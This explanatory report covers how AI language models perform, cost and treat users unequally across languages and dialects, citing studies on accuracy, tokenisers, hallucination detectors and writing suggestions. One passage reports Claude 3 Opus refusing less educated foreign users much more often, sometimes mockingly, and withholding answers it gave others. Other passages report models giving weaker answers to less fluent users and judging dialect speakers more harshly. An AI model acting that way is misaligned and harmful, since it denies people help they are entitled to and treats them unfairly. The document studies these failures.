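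The models also often failed to mention that a rule had exceptions or had recently changed. Max Read, a co-author of the study, said chatbots serve information "in an overconfident way" (ISD, 2026). Rathi and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-4o's Mandarin answers.

Democracy Reporting International, which put election questions to four chatbots in ten EU languages, warned that models tend to invent details where the internet has little information. The same shortage can leave users with few sources in their own language to check an answer against. When asked leading questions about elections, models also directed users to official sources less often in Spanish (69 percent of answers) than in English (81 percent). If the linked page is in English, it is of little use to someone who reads only Spanish.

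Programs called hallucination detectors estimate whether a model's answer is false. Some ask the model the same question several times and look for contradictions, while others examine the model's internal activity as it begins to answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

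The detectors' scores fell less than the models' accuracy did. Datta and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 percent is no better than random guessing. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 64 percent lower in Bengali than in English, while the score of a detector that examined internal activity was only 6 percent lower. On humanities exam questions, the two drops were much closer, at 36 percent for accuracy and 22 percent for the detector's score.

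These detectors had learned from examples in the language they were checking. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English, its average score on the questions about capitals fell from 80 percent in English to about 56 percent in Bengali and 52 percent in Urdu. Training it on all five languages recovered most of the loss. A company that builds a detector with English data alone could give Urdu speakers almost no protection.

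A detector that catches wrong answers equally well in every language would still let more mistakes through in languages where the model is less accurate. Llama 70B answered 86 percent of the questions about capitals correctly in English and about 37 percent in Bengali. If a detector caught 80 percent of wrong answers in both languages and wrongly flagged 20 percent of right ones, about 4 percent of the answers it let through would be wrong in English and about 30 percent in Bengali.

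Datta and colleagues tested older open models on short questions, and some of the translations were faulty, so these error rates don't apply to the best models of late 2026. The detectors that worked best need access to a model's internal activity, so a user can't simply add one to a commercial chat product.

Safeguards against harmful requests, and responses to people in a crisis, can also be less reliable in some languages than in English.

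### Compared with no advice at all

A chat model that is worse in Wolof than in English may still be better than anything else a Wolof speaker can consult. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the world's people lack essential health services. Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic may be choosing between a chat model, a neighbour's opinion and doing nothing, and comparing the model only with its own English answers leaves out those alternatives.

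Whether an imperfect adviser is better than none depends on how much good its right answers do and how much harm its wrong ones cause:

average benefit = (share right × benefit of a right answer) − (share wrong × harm of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model helps on average when it is right more than half the time. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. In the medical exam table, GPT-5 passes both thresholds in English but only the lower one in Wolof. Exam scores are a poor measure of how good advice is, but the calculation shows why the same model could be worth consulting in one language and not in another.

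It also shows that whether an imperfect model is worth using depends on the question. A model that explains how to prepare a rehydration drink can save a child's life, and the user may be able to check the recipe on a packet. If the model gives the wrong dose of a strong drug, the error can kill, and the user may have no way to check it. The case for using an imperfect model is therefore strongest for general information that is easy to verify, and weakest where a mistake would be severe and hard to notice.

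This argument is weaker for American elections, because voters can contact a local election office. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some obvious earlier errors but still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do. A voter who trusts a chatbot instead of calling the office may be worse off than one who never had a chatbot. Someone with a health problem could also be worse off if a reassuring answer persuades them to put off a trip to a clinic they could have reached.

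Even where a model is better than nothing, the gap isn't acceptable, because the realistic alternatives include a better model, if the user can afford it, and a product that searches official sources before it answers in Spanish. Researchers could measure the benefit directly by giving some people a chat model in their own language, leaving others with their usual sources of advice, and comparing how many in each group get the right treatment or cast a valid vote.

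## Who pays more, gets less or is pushed towards Western norms?

A model can answer equally well in two languages and still cost more to use in one of them. GPT-5 needs about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Hindi as for the same text in English, and five times as many in Odia, and software developers pay by the token. In experiments, models gave worse answers to users who wrote in English but seemed less educated or less fluent, and judged people more harshly if they wrote in African American English. AI writing suggestions also made Indians' essays a little more like Americans'. The evidence on prices is solid, but the evidence on unequal treatment comes from artificial tests, mostly of older or smaller models. There is very little evidence on whether any of this changes how many people use AI or which language they use it in.

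### What the same text costs

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. They then estimated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-support service with 100,000 chats, each using 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English:

monthly cost = token ratio × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

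On 5 November 2026, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In English, the service would use 80 million input tokens ($100) and 40 million output tokens ($400), for a total of $500. Marathi needs 1.82 times as many tokens, so the same service would cost $910. The table gives the same calculation for other languages and two cheaper models, using the token ratios, prices and exchange rate that Arimbur and colleagues collected.

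| Language | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (peak price) | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $500 | $72 | $38 |
| Hindi | $785 | $202 | $50 |
| Marathi | $910 | $216 | $53 |
| Odia | $2,505 | $402 | $55 |
| Santali | $6,860 | $464 | $69 |

The choice of model can affect the price more than the language does. A developer would pay about nine times as much for English on GPT-5 as for Odia on Sarvam's model, though Arimbur and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the answers. They also assume that real chats split into tokens much as their translated sentences do. Many developers attach long English instructions to every request, and these cost the same whatever language the customer uses, so the real gap between languages may be smaller. The three researchers work for a company that has built its own tokeniser for Indian languages, but the tokenisers they measured are public, so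 anyone can check their counts.

OpenAI's newer tokeniser cut the ratio from GPT-4's 4.8 to 1.6 in Hindi and from 12.5 to 5.0 in Odia, but raised it from 12.8 to 13.7 in Santali. With GPT-4's tokeniser, people could save between half and three quarters of their tokens by typing an Indian language in Latin letters. This makes little difference in most of the languages with the newer tokeniser, and usually uses more tokens with Sarvam's.

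The largest differences are in languages such as Khmer, which needed over ten times as many tokens as English with some tokenisers in RWS's M-GATE test, according to tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* RWS sells language services, so it has an interest in showing that AI models are unreliable across languages. But *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found a similar result with different texts. Khmer needed 14.3 times as many tokens as English with Mistral's tokeniser and 2.4 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser.

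Users of high-resource languages pay extra too. Serval found that French needs 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English, depending on the tokeniser. It also needs more tokens than Chinese on six of the seven tokenisers tested. About 18 points of the gap with English come from length, since the French translations had 18 percent more characters.

Comparing a language only with English can also hide a high price. Claude's current tokeniser needs 1.45 times as many tokens for French as for English, which is in the middle of the range. But it splits all text into smaller pieces, so the same English news articles came to 84,000 tokens with Claude and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. Developers choosing between companies should therefore compare the price of a whole document, because the amount of text per token varies between them.

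### When the extra tokens add up

The extra cost is tiny for a short question. Roy and colleagues calculated that, at GPT-4o's price in May 2026, the input for 1,000 short programming questions costs 18 cents more in Yoruba than in English. The difference becomes important for services with many users and for agents, which may resend the entire history of a task to the model at every step.

Serval simulated an agent that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each step, using the price of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. The French prompt, which uses 1.41 times as many tokens, crosses that threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those steps, the French user pays twice the rate per token, so each step costs 2.8 times as much. The total French bill rises to more than double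 the English one, but the gap narrows to 51 percent by step 80. The simulation leaves out discounts for text that the model has already processed, which would reduce both bills.

People who pay a monthly fee, or nothing, aren't charged per token, but they may reach a usage limit sooner, if the company counts tokens, or fill the context window earlier. In Serval's simulation, a window of 128,000 tokens is full after 19 steps in French and 26 in English. A model writes one token at a time, so a reply with three times as many tokens should take about three times as long. The user may hardly notice on a fast model. M-GATE found that the slowest models take about 100 times as long to respond as the fastest, so switching models could save far more time than switching languages.

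### Answers for people who seem less educated or less fluent

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. They put 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice and in English, to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They added a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country, and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography.

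On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Nationality alone made less difference. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians, while the other two models performed about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese people.

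Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. About 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In other cases Claude declined because the subject seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it gave other users the right answer. The other two models rarely refused anyone.

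These results probably exaggerate what users experienced even in 2024. People seldom introduce themselves before asking a science question, and an AI model wrote most of the biographies, some of which were caricatures. All three models are also old now. But chat products increasingly store details about their users, so a model may have information about someone's schooling even if they don't mention it in that conversation.

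Real users more often reveal their level of English through how they write. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took requests that Chinese speakers had typed into chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, each on a four-point scale. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another AI model rated the answers out of five.

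Answers were generally 0.04 to 0.14 points better for each one-point improvement in one of these qualities. Making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. Going from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential quality would therefore add about 0.4 points, as much as making the model 100 times larger.

Not all of this is unfair treatment, because content was one of the two most influential qualities, and requests with poor content were vague or undeveloped, which gave the model less to work with. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, those with better vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers, but those with better grammar didn't. The models imitated weak organisation and a narrow vocabulary but didn't copy spelling mistakes. Someone who asks for help with an English job application because their English is poor may therefore get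 a correctly spelled but weaker letter. The study used imitations of learners' English, and the AI grader agreed only moderately with human raters.

### Judgements based on dialect

A model can also treat people unequally when someone else uses it to judge them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speakers. Without mentioning race, the researchers showed 12 models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions in standard American English. They measured how likely each model was to follow the tweet with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

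The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs than standard English. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. The trials were unrealistic, so these figures are evidence of prejudice in the models but don't predict court decisions.

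When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4 gave only positive traits, such as "brilliant". Training on human ratings seemed to have removed the prejudice from answers that mentioned race, but not from judgements based on dialect. Most of the models tested were small and dated from 2020 or earlier, but larger models showed more of the hidden prejudice. Tests with other dialects and with misspelled text suggested that the models weren't simply marking down all nonstandard text.

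Two studies from 2026 found the same bias in somewhat newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately. They grew when the models rated both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants could therefore get more biased results than one who has it score each application alone.

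Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, whereas GPT-4 gave African Americans positive traits when Hofmann and colleagues named the group. The results may differ because training taught models to be careful when a group of people is named, but not when a dialect is. Extra training to rate both versions equally reduced the bias for some traits and increased it for others.

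The other study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), covers Nigerian English. It gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants, but it lost that advantage as the relationship became more personal. The models therefore seem to respond to a variety's prestige as well as to the group that speaks it. However, an AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which two native speakers then checked.

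Neither 2026 study tested the strongest models or real decisions about jobs or housing. A new study could do both fairly easily by giving current commercial models real applications in two dialects and comparing which applications they recommend.

### Writing with AI suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran a controlled experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote without AI, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

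| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35 percent | 30 percent |
| Share of text that came from the AI | 53 percent | 42 percent |

Indians saved slightly more time than Americans, though the difference could be chance. This doesn't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans benefited more. Americans gained more speed only per accepted suggestion, which is weak evidence that the suggestions suited Indians worse, because Indians accepted more suggestions and each additional one probably helps less. Indians also edited or deleted accepted suggestions in somewhat more of their texts, which is better evidence.

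The evidence that the suggestions changed people's writing is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. With AI, Indians' writing moved towards unaided American writing more than Americans' writing moved towards unaided Indian writing, though both shifts were small. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 91 percent of the time without AI and 84 percent with it. For the emails, which contained few references to food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent.

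Some of the influence was easy to see. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. No Indian who wrote alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three texts written with AI. Christmas was about equally common with or without AI. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those who used AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many festivals.

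The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI. The statistical tests also treated thousands of comparisons between texts as independent, although each text appeared in many of them, so the results are less certain than they look. Americans' texts also became more alike, so part of the effect is a general loss of variety rather than a move towards the West. GPT-4o could make Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so a product that took its user's location into account might do less harm.

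Other results are mixed. Fleisig and colleagues, cited by Kondapally and colleagues and by Abdullah and Orji, studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English. The models mostly replied in standard American English whatever variety the user wrote in, and native speakers found the replies to Nigerian English and other less prestigious varieties more condescending. By contrast, the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested partly imitated the user's vocabulary and way of organising ideas. A chat model that adapts to its user may do less to push people towards one style than an autocomplete tool that offers everyone the same first suggestion.

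### Who uses AI

In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent, according to Bengio and colleagues. The World Bank argues that models are less useful in poorer countries, which would give people there less reason to use AI, but it offers no figures on use to support the argument.

Comparing countries can't show how much of the difference in chat model use comes from the quality of the answers. Mobile data is often expensive for most people in the places where models do worst in the local language, and many of them wouldn't use a chat model even if its answers in Hausa, for example, were perfect.

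Public collections of conversations aren't much help either. Zhou and colleagues kept more writing requests in Chinese than in English from one collection, but more than two and a half times as many in English as in Chinese from another. The mix depends on who happened to contribute and how the researchers filtered the requests.

AI companies could separate these causes using their own records. Releasing a model that is much better in Yoruba suddenly improves quality without changing incomes or data prices in Nigeria. If Yoruba conversations from Nigeria then increase much faster than English ones, poor quality was probably holding people back. If they don't, cost, access or habit is the more likely explanation.

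### Does weak performance push people towards English?

Bilingual people have a reason to use English with chatbots if it gives them better answers or costs them less. Zhou and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Dedema, Goh and Zhang, say that bilingual people may tend to use English with chatbots even when it isn't their first language. But poor answers in other languages may not be the reason. They may have learned their profession in English, or need the result in English for work.

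Speakers of smaller languages may also be drawn towards a large neighbouring language rather than English. Serval found that, with current tokenisers, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needs about 45 percent more tokens in Breton than in French, and 130 percent more in Tahitian. These are rough figures from a single document, but they suggest that a Breton or Tahitian speaker who also speaks French could save tokens by switching to French.

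Switching to English has drawbacks. Someone who writes English less fluently may get a weaker answer, and INCLUDE-2.0 showed that some strong models recall local facts less well in English. If many people switched, companies would collect fewer conversations in the smaller language and have less reason to improve their models in it. This feedback loop is plausible, but confirming it would take years of records.

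The opposite argument is that AI can help small languages survive. A Fijian speaker who can have any English website translated has less need to read English, and a small publisher can afford to put out books in Fijian. tcworld reports that translation quality in low-resource languages has roughly doubled across the models M-GATE tested, but according to the figures in RWS's own paper, only the best models have improved that much.

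Good translation scores don't guarantee good Fijian. GPT-5.5, the best translator in M-GATE, did worse than guessing at judging whether deliberately tricky Fijian sentences were grammatical, and Meta's Muse Spark got 23 percent right. If people publish such a model's translations unchecked, they could fill the Fijian web with mistakes, as happened to the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In an RWS survey of 200 senior managers, 65 percent said AI had slowed the work of adapting content for other languages by creating more rework. Large companies can pay people to do that work, but many small languages have few professional translators.
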